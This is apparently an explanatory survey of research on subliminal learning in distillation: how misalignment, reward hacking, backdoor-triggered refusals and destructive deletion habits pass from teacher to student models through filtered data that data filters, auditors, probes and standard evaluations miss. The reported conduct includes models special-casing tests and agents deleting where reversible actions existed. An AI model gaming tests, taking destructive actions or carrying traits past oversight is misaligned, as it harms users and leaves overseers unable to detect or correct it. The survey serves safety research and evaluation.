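Tang and Yen also fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-7B students of the original and harm-accepting teachers further on examples from a safety dataset. Harm avoidance fell to about 3% in both students, and compliance with harmful requests rose from about 21% to 60%. Since the two students ended up almost the same, their earlier teachers can't be the main cause of these changes. Either the further fine-tuning eroded their safety training, or they learned bad habits from the new data. Telling which would require repeating the test with another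 dataset of similar size.

### Habits that rarely appear in the text

A habit that appears only in unusual circumstances may not come across at all. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studies teachers with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's behavior when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the teachers refuse almost every time. The paper reports that students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained to match the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more. How much they inherited also depended on how often the trigger appeared in the training data.

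The teacher's probabilities also cover outputs it could have written but didn't. Suppose a teacher gives a refusal a probability of 1% on some ordinary prompt. A single sampled answer will probably not include the refusal, but a student that matches the probabilities learns about that 1% every time it trains on the prompt. A search of the teacher's text can therefore miss a habit that the student can learn from the probabilities.

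## Can a trait pass through data that shows no sign of it?

In several experiments, student models have picked up a teacher model's preferences, or its willingness to do harm, from number sequences and routine tool calls that had passed filters for any mention of the trait. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. The effect is usually strongest when the teacher and student started from the same weights, and its size depends heavily on the model, the trait and the training settings.

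### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a fixed format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

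When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student trained on the teacher's numbers named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version published in *Nature*. The figure was 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the change.

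Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with a misaligned teacher's reasoning about maths problems, although they kept only correct answers and reasoning that looked aligned. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned. Liu, Dong and colleagues later ran an experiment with number sequences in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) and classified 29.55% of a Qwen student's valid responses as misaligned.

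Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and placing examples in a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the trait. None of these methods detected the traits reliably. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased Qwen teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

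Other models mostly didn't learn from the numbers, which is the best evidence that the numbers contained no readable hint. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

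### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount d. The student takes one small gradient step toward the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be unrelated to what the teacher learned.

For small changes, a model's outputs respond to its parameters almost linearly. If the matrix J describes that response, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. When the student minimizes half the squared difference with learning rate η, its step is

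ηJᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer unless the teacher's change, d, has no effect on the outputs the student is matching. If d came from a gradient step toward loving owls, the student also moves slightly toward loving owls.

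A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. The strength of its preference for owls is a, and a + b determines the numbers it writes. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0. Training then raises the teacher's a to 0.1, which raises its number output to 0.1. A student that matches this output by gradient descent ends with a = 0.05 and b = 0.05, so it acquires half the teacher's preference without any data about owls. In a differently built student whose numbers depend on b − a, matching the same output would lower a to −0.05.

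*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof holds only near the starting point that the teacher and student share. The proof gives no minimum size for the effect and doesn't guarantee that later steps keep moving the student toward the teacher. It also doesn't cover a filter that discards some of the teacher's outputs. It doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because a teacher that gets its preference from an instruction has the same weights as the student. Using the theorem there requires assuming that the instruction acts like a small change in the weights.

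### Many steps, and different starting weights

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first step, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

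At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the positive overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. So a very slight bias toward the trait, repeated over about 300 updates, was enough to transfer it. This experiment doesn't show whether the bias lasts as long in a large language model.

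The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, so traits could also pass between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that such transfer does occur, though it is usually much weaker. They trained pairs of 160-million-parameter Pythia models on number sequences from teachers with a favorite animal, and counted the students whose preference for that animal exceeded that of every control student.

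| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these results may overstate how much transfer would happen in practice. Still, using an unrelated teacher reduces the risk but does not remove it.

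### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a more dangerous trait than a favorite animal: a tendency to delete things when milder options are available.

The teacher in one experiment was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. It then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words such as "delete", "remove", "purge" and "clean". The student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, trained only on the plans that remained.

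The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where the model could delete something or take a reversible action like archiving it. In a second version, the model's tool calls took effect in a simulated environment, and it could investigate for several turns before acting.

| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, calls executed | Executed episodes ending in destruction |
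|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The format-matched teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student is the best comparison because distillation itself taught all the students to write short plans that committed to one action immediately, and sometimes that action was destructive. Most of this effect disappeared once the models could investigate first, but the deletion teacher's student still made a destructive first choice 20 percentage points more often than the format-matched student.

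Results varied widely around the average. Three repetitions of the whole procedure gave destructive first choices on 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the plan-only tasks. All three are above the original model's 1.2%, but a developer who ran the procedure once could have concluded that the problem was severe or fairly small, depending on the run. The effect also appeared in larger Qwen models, where the rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion.

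Ordinary tests would probably have missed the change. The student's scores on general knowledge and maths stayed close to the original model's. The trait showed mainly when the instructions left the choice open. When a task explicitly prohibited destruction, students in nearly every configuration obeyed at least 97% of the time.

### What the filter and the auditor missed

The keyword filter made one clear mistake, missing a call to a tool named "purge_records". Dang and colleagues then added an automated auditor, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to flag any plan that hinted at disposing of something. In a small check, it caught all five destructive plans that contained no filtered keyword and passed all three harmless plans. On the filtered data, it removed only the plan with the "purge_records" call.

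Transfer did not fall after the auditor filtered the data. The average rate of destructive first choices rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, but the increase is probably noise, since removing a single plan changed one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

The remaining plans looked harmless. One, for a task about recording load test results, only called the tool that generates reports. Dang and colleagues found that the visible actions in the deletion teacher's plans were, on average, less consequential than those in the format-matched teacher's plans. A student that copied only those actions should have become more cautious.

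The filter itself may have passed on some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans, and in one repetition only 22 of the 60 task prompts remained. If the teacher proposes deletion whenever a task involves old records, the filter will discard all those plans, and the student will get no examples of handling old records carefully. Auditing the plans one at a time can't reveal what is missing from the set.

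The three repetitions fit this idea. The student with the fewest surviving plans (64) made destructive choices most often, and the student with the most (245) made them least often. But a more strongly biased teacher would also write more plans that the filter discards, and it might pass on more of its bias in some other way. In the larger Qwen models, the trait still transferred when the filter kept most of the plans, so the effect doesn't require heavy filtering.

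### When the student writes all the text

On-policy distillation would block the signal if it were only in the teacher's text, because the student writes everything and the teacher only scores the tokens. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using teachers they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice.

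Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher. The training prompts were harmless and covered 29 topics. When the teacher wrote the answers, a filter removed those that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged misaligned by a stricter standard than the one used in the final test. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers after training. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

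| Training method | Trained on general prompts | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the general prompts, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and nearly as much as matching all the teacher's probabilities. On maths problems, on-policy distillation transferred about as much as fine-tuning. The maths test is more like the owl experiment, because the general prompts included requests for advice and tutoring, where a teacher's bad judgment can affect many ordinary word choices.

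The training signal can pass on a trait without any harmful text. Suppose the student writes a sensible sentence about seeing a doctor, and gives the first word a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives it 0.2. The word's advantage is log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.92, so training makes the sensible sentence less likely. The sentence contains nothing that a text filter should remove.

Before each update, Askin and colleagues used Gemini to remove misaligned answers from the student's own text, which left 80–85% of the samples. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. The misalignment therefore didn't depend on the student occasionally writing a harmful answer and the teacher rewarding it.

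Other experiments varied which model wrote the text and which supplied the probabilities. When a Qwen3-14B teacher with bad medical tutoring habits supplied the probabilities, its student's misalignment averaged 52.8% on text from that teacher and 51.7% on text from a model with bad habits in sports summaries. When the sports model supplied the probabilities on the medical model's text, the average was 12.8%. In another test, a Llama student matched a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions to maths problems, which neither model had written, and 21.8% of the student's answers were misaligned.

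On-policy distillation can also pass traits between different models. Tang and colleagues used it to transfer a preference for bears and succeeded in 26 of 30 such pairs. The students' text contained no animal references, so the trait was visible only in the teacher's probabilities. Training compared these with the student's probabilities for every possible next token, including "bear". Removing animal names from that comparison sharply reduced transfer in Pythia-160M, and nearly eliminated it when a Pythia-160M teacher trained a Pythia-410M student.

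Unlike a choice of language, poor judgment about what to recommend can affect the teacher's scores no matter how an answer begins. The students that kept to English in the experiment by Piskorz and colleagues are therefore not a counterexample.

So on-policy data solve the statistical problem without removing the teacher's influence. Importance weights near 1 and a high effective sample size show only that the student wrote the text, and neither depends on which model scored it.

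### What carries the trait?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and some of them may describe different parts of the same process.

Zur and colleagues suggested that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated numbers, called entangled tokens, because the model's outputs are not independent. In their account, the teacher then writes those numbers more often, and training the student to write them raises the student's probability of "owl". But Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer continued after they removed the entangled tokens from the data, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi and colleagues located the signal at a small number of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens.

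Individual numbers may still matter in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's answers. Training on these sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect.

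A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activations. Blank and colleagues use this idea to offer a fuller explanation. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding such a vector, and that a student trained on the numbers the model generates under that instruction learns a similar vector.

The causal evidence is good. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, even though the teacher still had the instruction. Adding the student's learned vector to the untrained model reproduced much of the preference, and undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer, since across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could induce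 directly were generally the ones that students learned from numbers.

The steering vector also explains why transfer fails between different models. It affects both the meaning of what a model writes and many details peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the meaning but leaves the details, and there is no reason for those details to be linked to cats in a different model. However, the vector doesn't account for the whole effect, and most of the evidence comes from teachers that were instructed to have the preference. In Pythia models, Tang and colleagues found that how well a vector worked no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

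**Gradual drift.** Liu and colleagues focus on how the trait builds up during training. For each answer r, they measure how much more likely the model is to write it with the biased instruction than without:

G = log P(r | biased instruction) − log P(r | neutral instruction)

This is the log of the importance weight between the teacher with the biased instruction and the same model without it. Its average over the instructed teacher's answers is the KL divergence between the two, which is positive whenever the instruction changes what the teacher writes. So an answer contains, on average, slight evidence for the instruction, even if no single answer reveals it.

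It is hard to predict from G how one answer will affect the student. The correlation between G and the student's movement toward the trait was between 0.05 and 0.27 after a single update, and between 0.77 and 0.85 after 200 updates on groups of answers with similar values of G. Part of this increase comes from grouping, which averages out much of the noise in individual answers. Penalizing movement toward the trait cut the Qwen student's misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, which is better evidence than the correlations that this movement causes the misalignment. In Llama, though, sorting the data by G made little difference to how misaligned the students became.

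Some supposedly hidden signals are readable. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related effect in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions while favoring, for example, the United Kingdom. A filter and a language-model judge removed every answer that seemed to show the preference, but students still learned it, even when they came from a different model family. Later investigation found subtle traces that human readers and language models could often identify. Transfer between unrelated models may therefore indicate that the filter missed some ordinary meaning in the data.

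None of this identifies what passed the trait to the students in the deletion experiment. Dang and colleagues could tell the teachers' plans apart by their phrasing and choice of tools, but couldn't link either difference to the students' behavior.

### When does the effect appear?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose *rank* limits how many directions the change can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights.

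Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, however, the trait transferred strongly at every rank they tested and when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA in Pythia. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports only a small decline in transfer between ranks 8 and 256 in a Qwen model that handles images.

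The amount of distinct data matters more than the length of training. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, high-rank students that made 40 passes over 10,000 sequences learned less of the preference than students that made two passes over 25,800. A developer who tests a small sample of a teacher's data could therefore miss a trait that the full set would transfer. Penalties that kept the student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened transfer, although one might expect them to limit side effects. The deletion and on-policy misalignment experiments both used LoRA, so neither shows how strongly those traits would transfer when all the weights are trained.

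The effect also varies by model family. van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller one in Gemma 3 4B, and almost none in Ministral 8B. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 with number sequences, although the same model picked up deletion and misalignment from other data. A failure to transfer one trait through numbers is therefore weak evidence that a model is immune.

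The choice of trait can even reverse the result. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen student named Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers, the student became less likely to name that animal. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Conditional habits may be harder to pass on. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behavior, though the teacher's own habit was also weaker.

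Finally, the trait may appear only in a context that resembles the student's training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At one rank, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the same system prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. An evaluation that uses a different system prompt from the training data could therefore miss the trait almost entirely.

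## What has the oversight process evaluated when the data come from elsewhere?

A developer's *oversight process* consists of the graders, reward models, data filters, monitors and evaluations it uses to judge data and models. When a model learns from another policy's text, the developer can examine the individual trajectories, the policy that wrote them, or the policy that results from training.

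Evaluating a set of trajectories can give a very different result from evaluating the policy that generated them. If a policy cheats on 28% of its coding tasks and a filter removes every cheating attempt, the remaining trajectories are all honest even though they came from a policy that cheats. Neither evaluation measures how often a model trained on those trajectories will cheat.

| What the developer checks | What a clean result shows | What remains open |
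|---|---|---|
| The trajectories | These texts lack the flaws the grader looked for | What else the texts contain, and how the policy behaves on other attempts |
| The policy that wrote them | It rarely fails on the tested prompts | How often a model trained on its text fails |
| The trained policy | It rarely fails on the tested prompts | How it behaves on other prompts |

### The argument

The concern about training on another policy's data has this form:

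1. Evidence about the trajectories, the policy that wrote them or the trained policy does not automatically apply to the other two.
2. Training can carry over features of the trajectories that the grader did not score.
3. So the trained policy may behave in ways that nobody has assessed.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that nobody has tested the trained policy in the situations where the behavior appears. Without that assumption, the premises show only that checking the data and the old policy can't replace testing the new one.

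### An illustration with 10,000 clean transcripts

In a hypothetical example of the first premise, a developer grades 10,000 transcripts from an old policy and finds no failures. If the policy's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − f)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when f is about 0.03%, so the developer can be 95% confident that f is no higher than about 0.03%. With n clean transcripts, the bound is about 3/n.

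The developer then trains the policy further and wants to reuse the same transcripts to evaluate the new version. Importance weighting leaves an effective sample size (ESS) of 200. Treating the data as 200 clean transcripts gives a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 50 times the earlier bound.

This is only a rule of thumb, because the ESS doesn't depend on which transcripts are failures. The new policy's failure rate is the old policy's average of w × F, where w is a transcript's weight and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures are unrelated to the weights, the new rate equals the old one and the 0.03% bound still holds. But training may have made failures in particular more likely. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the new rate to

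√(average of w² × f)

An ESS share of 2% corresponds to an average squared weight of 50, so the limit is √(50 × 0.0003), or about 12%.

| Assumption about the new policy | Upper bound on its failure rate |
|---|---|
| Failures are unrelated to the weights | 0.03% |
| The transcripts are worth 200 clean ones | 1.5% |
| The true ESS share is 2%, and failures may have the largest weights | 12% |
| Failures may include behavior the old policy could not produce | None |

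Even calculating the 12% figure requires knowing the true effective sample size (ESS) share, which may not be possible to determine from the transcripts. In the worst case, the failing trajectories have importance weights of about 400, and none of them is in the sample.

In practice, the last row of the table also covers behavior the old policy would almost never have shown. The other bounds assume that the grader recognizes every failure. If it misses half of them, the 0.03% bound becomes 0.06%.

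In distillation, the teacher and student usually differ so much that this calculation is useless, so a teacher's clean record gives no statistical bound on the student's failure rate. The record can still be informative. Tang and Yen's student models, for instance, tended to become more or less willing to accept harm depending on their teacher.

A teacher's failures can also indicate where to test the student. Askin and colleagues compared students of two misaligned Qwen3-14B teachers, each trained to behave badly on one kind of request.

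| Request to the student | Misaligned answers, teacher trained on bad medical tutoring | Misaligned answers, teacher trained on bad sports summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 8.5% |
| Medical advice | 74.8% | 22.2% |
| Financial tutoring | 45.2% | 10.5% |
| Sports summaries | 25.8% | 24.5% |

The researchers had misaligned the medical teacher on tutoring, but its student did worst on medical advice. So a developer who knows that a teacher behaves badly on one task should test the student on related tasks as well as that one.

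### A reward hacker trained on honest solutions

The clearest test of the second premise is Azarbal and colleagues' *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and the tests its code had to pass, including one incorrect test. A solution counted as a *reward hack* if it added a special case to pass the incorrect test. The model hacked 28% of the time when a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant adding special cases.

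The team sampled ten solutions to each problem under this prompt and selected ones that weren't hacks. A language-model judge and a manual check then removed the remaining hacks, leaving 146 honest solutions. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model with the hack-encouraging instruction still in the prompt and another with it removed. Removing it made the data off-policy, because the solutions had been sampled with the instruction in the prompt.

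The copy that kept the instruction hacked less after training, while the copy trained without it hacked significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind. Neither copy's data contained rewarded hacks, so grading mistakes can't explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that the filter judged the code, while training also reinforced the reasoning that came before it. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model considered working around a wrong test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, then wrote the correct function. Training on such passages without the instruction could lead the model to think about getting around tests unprompted, and sometimes do so.

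Part of the effect could instead be subliminal learning. To check this, the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The team concluded that the effect wasn't purely subliminal, and the readable mentions of tests support that conclusion. Training on the code alone would be a better check, and Azarbal agreed with commenters that it was worth doing.

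The labels were probably close to perfect. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed, and the team first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. But both versions use the same set of coding problems, and the team thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models reward hack. The experiment shows that correct labels aren't sufficient, but not how often this matters in ordinary training.

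MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Askin and colleagues, studied reward hacking in production training pipelines and found that filtering out the episodes with hacks did not remove the misalignment that followed. Askin and colleagues treat this as a case of subliminal learning. The result alone doesn't establish that, because the remaining episodes could have contained readable reasoning about hacking, as Azarbal and colleagues' data did.

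### Reward models fitted to an older policy

Oversight tools can also depend on whose text a developer used to build them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The policy then trains to get high scores from the reward model. The pairs usually come from the policy before this training, so the reward model's training data are off-policy almost as soon as the policy starts training.

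As the policy changes, its answers become less like the answers its reward model was trained on, and the model's score for it can keep rising while people's opinion of its answers stagnates or falls. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the old policy's answers might not fix this. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and the best approximation for the old answers may not be the best for the new ones.

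They propose weighting the old comparisons toward answers the current policy would write. If p is the current policy and q the old one, a comparison of answers a and b gets the weight

w = [p(a)/q(a)] × [p(b)/q(b)]

People's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio. If the current policy is four times as likely as the policy that generated the data to write one answer, and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 4 × 1/2 = 2.

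In the main summarization experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% with one corrected reward model and 73.6% with two. These win rates come from a larger reward model used in place of human judges.

The importance weights may explain only a small part of this gain. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that limits how far the policy moves, measuring distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, the new penalty alone won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with one corrected reward model and 71.7% with two. So the case for repairing a reward model by reweighting old comparisons is weaker than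 the main results suggest.

A reward model can also lose accuracy when it judges a different model's answers. Models differ in the length and structure of their reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 7% for one type of reward model on another policy's responses. The drop was much larger in *Echo-N1* (2025), where a reward model for empathetic conversation was 93.3% accurate on data like its training data and 69.0% accurate when Kimi-K2 wrote the candidate answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new policy, because the conversations and preference labels in the first test came from the same annotators as the training data.

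A reward model that ranks finished answers well may still be a poor guide for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores reward models by how often they pick the right answer from four. Across 113 reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they chose the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy. When 17 reward models were each used to train that same policy with RL, decent ones built from the policy's own model lineage worked about equally well, while top scorers built from a different starting model often failed to improve the policy. This may be because RL moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, whereas choosing among finished answers leaves the policy unchanged, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

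### Probes fitted to another model's activations

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A developer might train one to detect harmful requests or signs of misbehavior, then hope to keep using it after the model changes.

Whether a probe still works when moved to another model depends on what it detects. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through each pair of models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. They measured accuracy as the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

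For several properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, the simplest probes transferred from another model kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing. Transferred probes did worse on sycophancy, which required predicting whether the monitored model would change its answer to agree with the user. One kind of probe scored 0.82 when trained on the monitored model and 0.62 when transferred. A simpler kind fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

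Some of this loss arises because two models can give in to the user on different prompts, and on those prompts even a perfect predictor of one model's behavior would be wrong about the other's. For the simpler probes, Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the loss to these disagreements and 69% to imperfect transfer of the probe's direction. On a narrower set of prompts shared by both models, disagreements accounted for 98% of the loss.

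There is good evidence that some probes survive distillation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. He applied them unchanged to the DeepSeek-R1 students built on the same base models, and to instruction-tuned versions. The further training rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, yet on the main test set the probes' scores changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

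However, a probe that still detects harmful requests doesn't show how the student will respond to them. The probes also relied partly on how alarming a prompt sounded. On a second test set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Can the developer just test the trained model?

One could object that the source of the data doesn't matter if the developer tests the finished model. In the illustration, 10,000 clean transcripts from the new policy would restore the 0.03% bound without any weights. Such tests provide the most direct evidence available, and they answer the third step of the argument for the situations they include.

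The difficulty is choosing which situations to test. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it eight general questions unrelated to recipes, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers, which gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers to those questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

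The same thing happened with code. After GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The figure was 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to answer in the form of a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples could also pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

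The evaluations that exposed these failures used cues from the training data, so knowing the data helps a developer choose better evaluations. This knowledge is harder to get when the data come from elsewhere. For example, someone who received only the honest solutions from Azarbal and colleagues' experiment wouldn't know that the model had been told to pass the tests by any means when it wrote them.

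These experiments show that a standard test can miss something a model has learned, even when the model does well on it. They don't show that clean-looking data often produce hidden misbehavior, because the researchers deliberately put the poisonous recipes and insecure code in the data, and a careful reviewer could have found them.

### Does on-policy training avoid the problem?

Training on the learner's own attempts can produce unexamined behavior too. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first fine-tuned it to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when a question had the label "Distribution: A" and refused when the label was B. Bob did the reverse. The questions were the same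 under both labels.

They then trained the model with RL on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model wrote all the training text, and every reward was correct. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to 0%, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a model that mixes several fixed policies. Policy i has a share wᵢ of the mixture and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. The shares depend on adjustable scores ηᵢ through the softmax function, and gradient ascent changes those scores at the rate

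dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the mixture's average reward. Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with the larger share grows faster, even if it behaves much worse on other tasks. The rewards provide no reason to prefer it, because the grader never sees those other tasks.

The team acknowledges that this example is artificial. Alice's refusals also came from the fine-tuning transcripts, which the researchers had written, so off-policy data introduced the bad behavior and on-policy training then selected it. The goblin habit in OpenAI's ChatGPT is a more natural case, since the model picked it up while learning from its own attempts.

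One advantage of on-policy training for oversight is that the grader judges the learner's own attempts. If the learner starts doing something new in 1% of its attempts on the training tasks, a batch of 512 fresh attempts will contain about five examples. A fixed dataset from another model will contain none of the learner's attempts, however long training continues. On-policy training doesn't help, though, with features the grader ignores or tasks it never sees.

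Dubiński and colleagues found some direct evidence that the source of the data matters. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned models on bad behavior under a prompt that presented it as acceptable, a method meant to keep the behavior from spreading. Misbehavior triggered by similar prompts was generally less common when the model had written the training answers itself, but it did not disappear.

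### Inspecting stored data

A developer can hold a stored dataset back from training until several graders have checked it, and can search it again if a problem appears later, as OpenAI did when it searched its fine-tuning data for creature words. A developer can also save live rollouts for later review, but by then the model has usually already learned from them.

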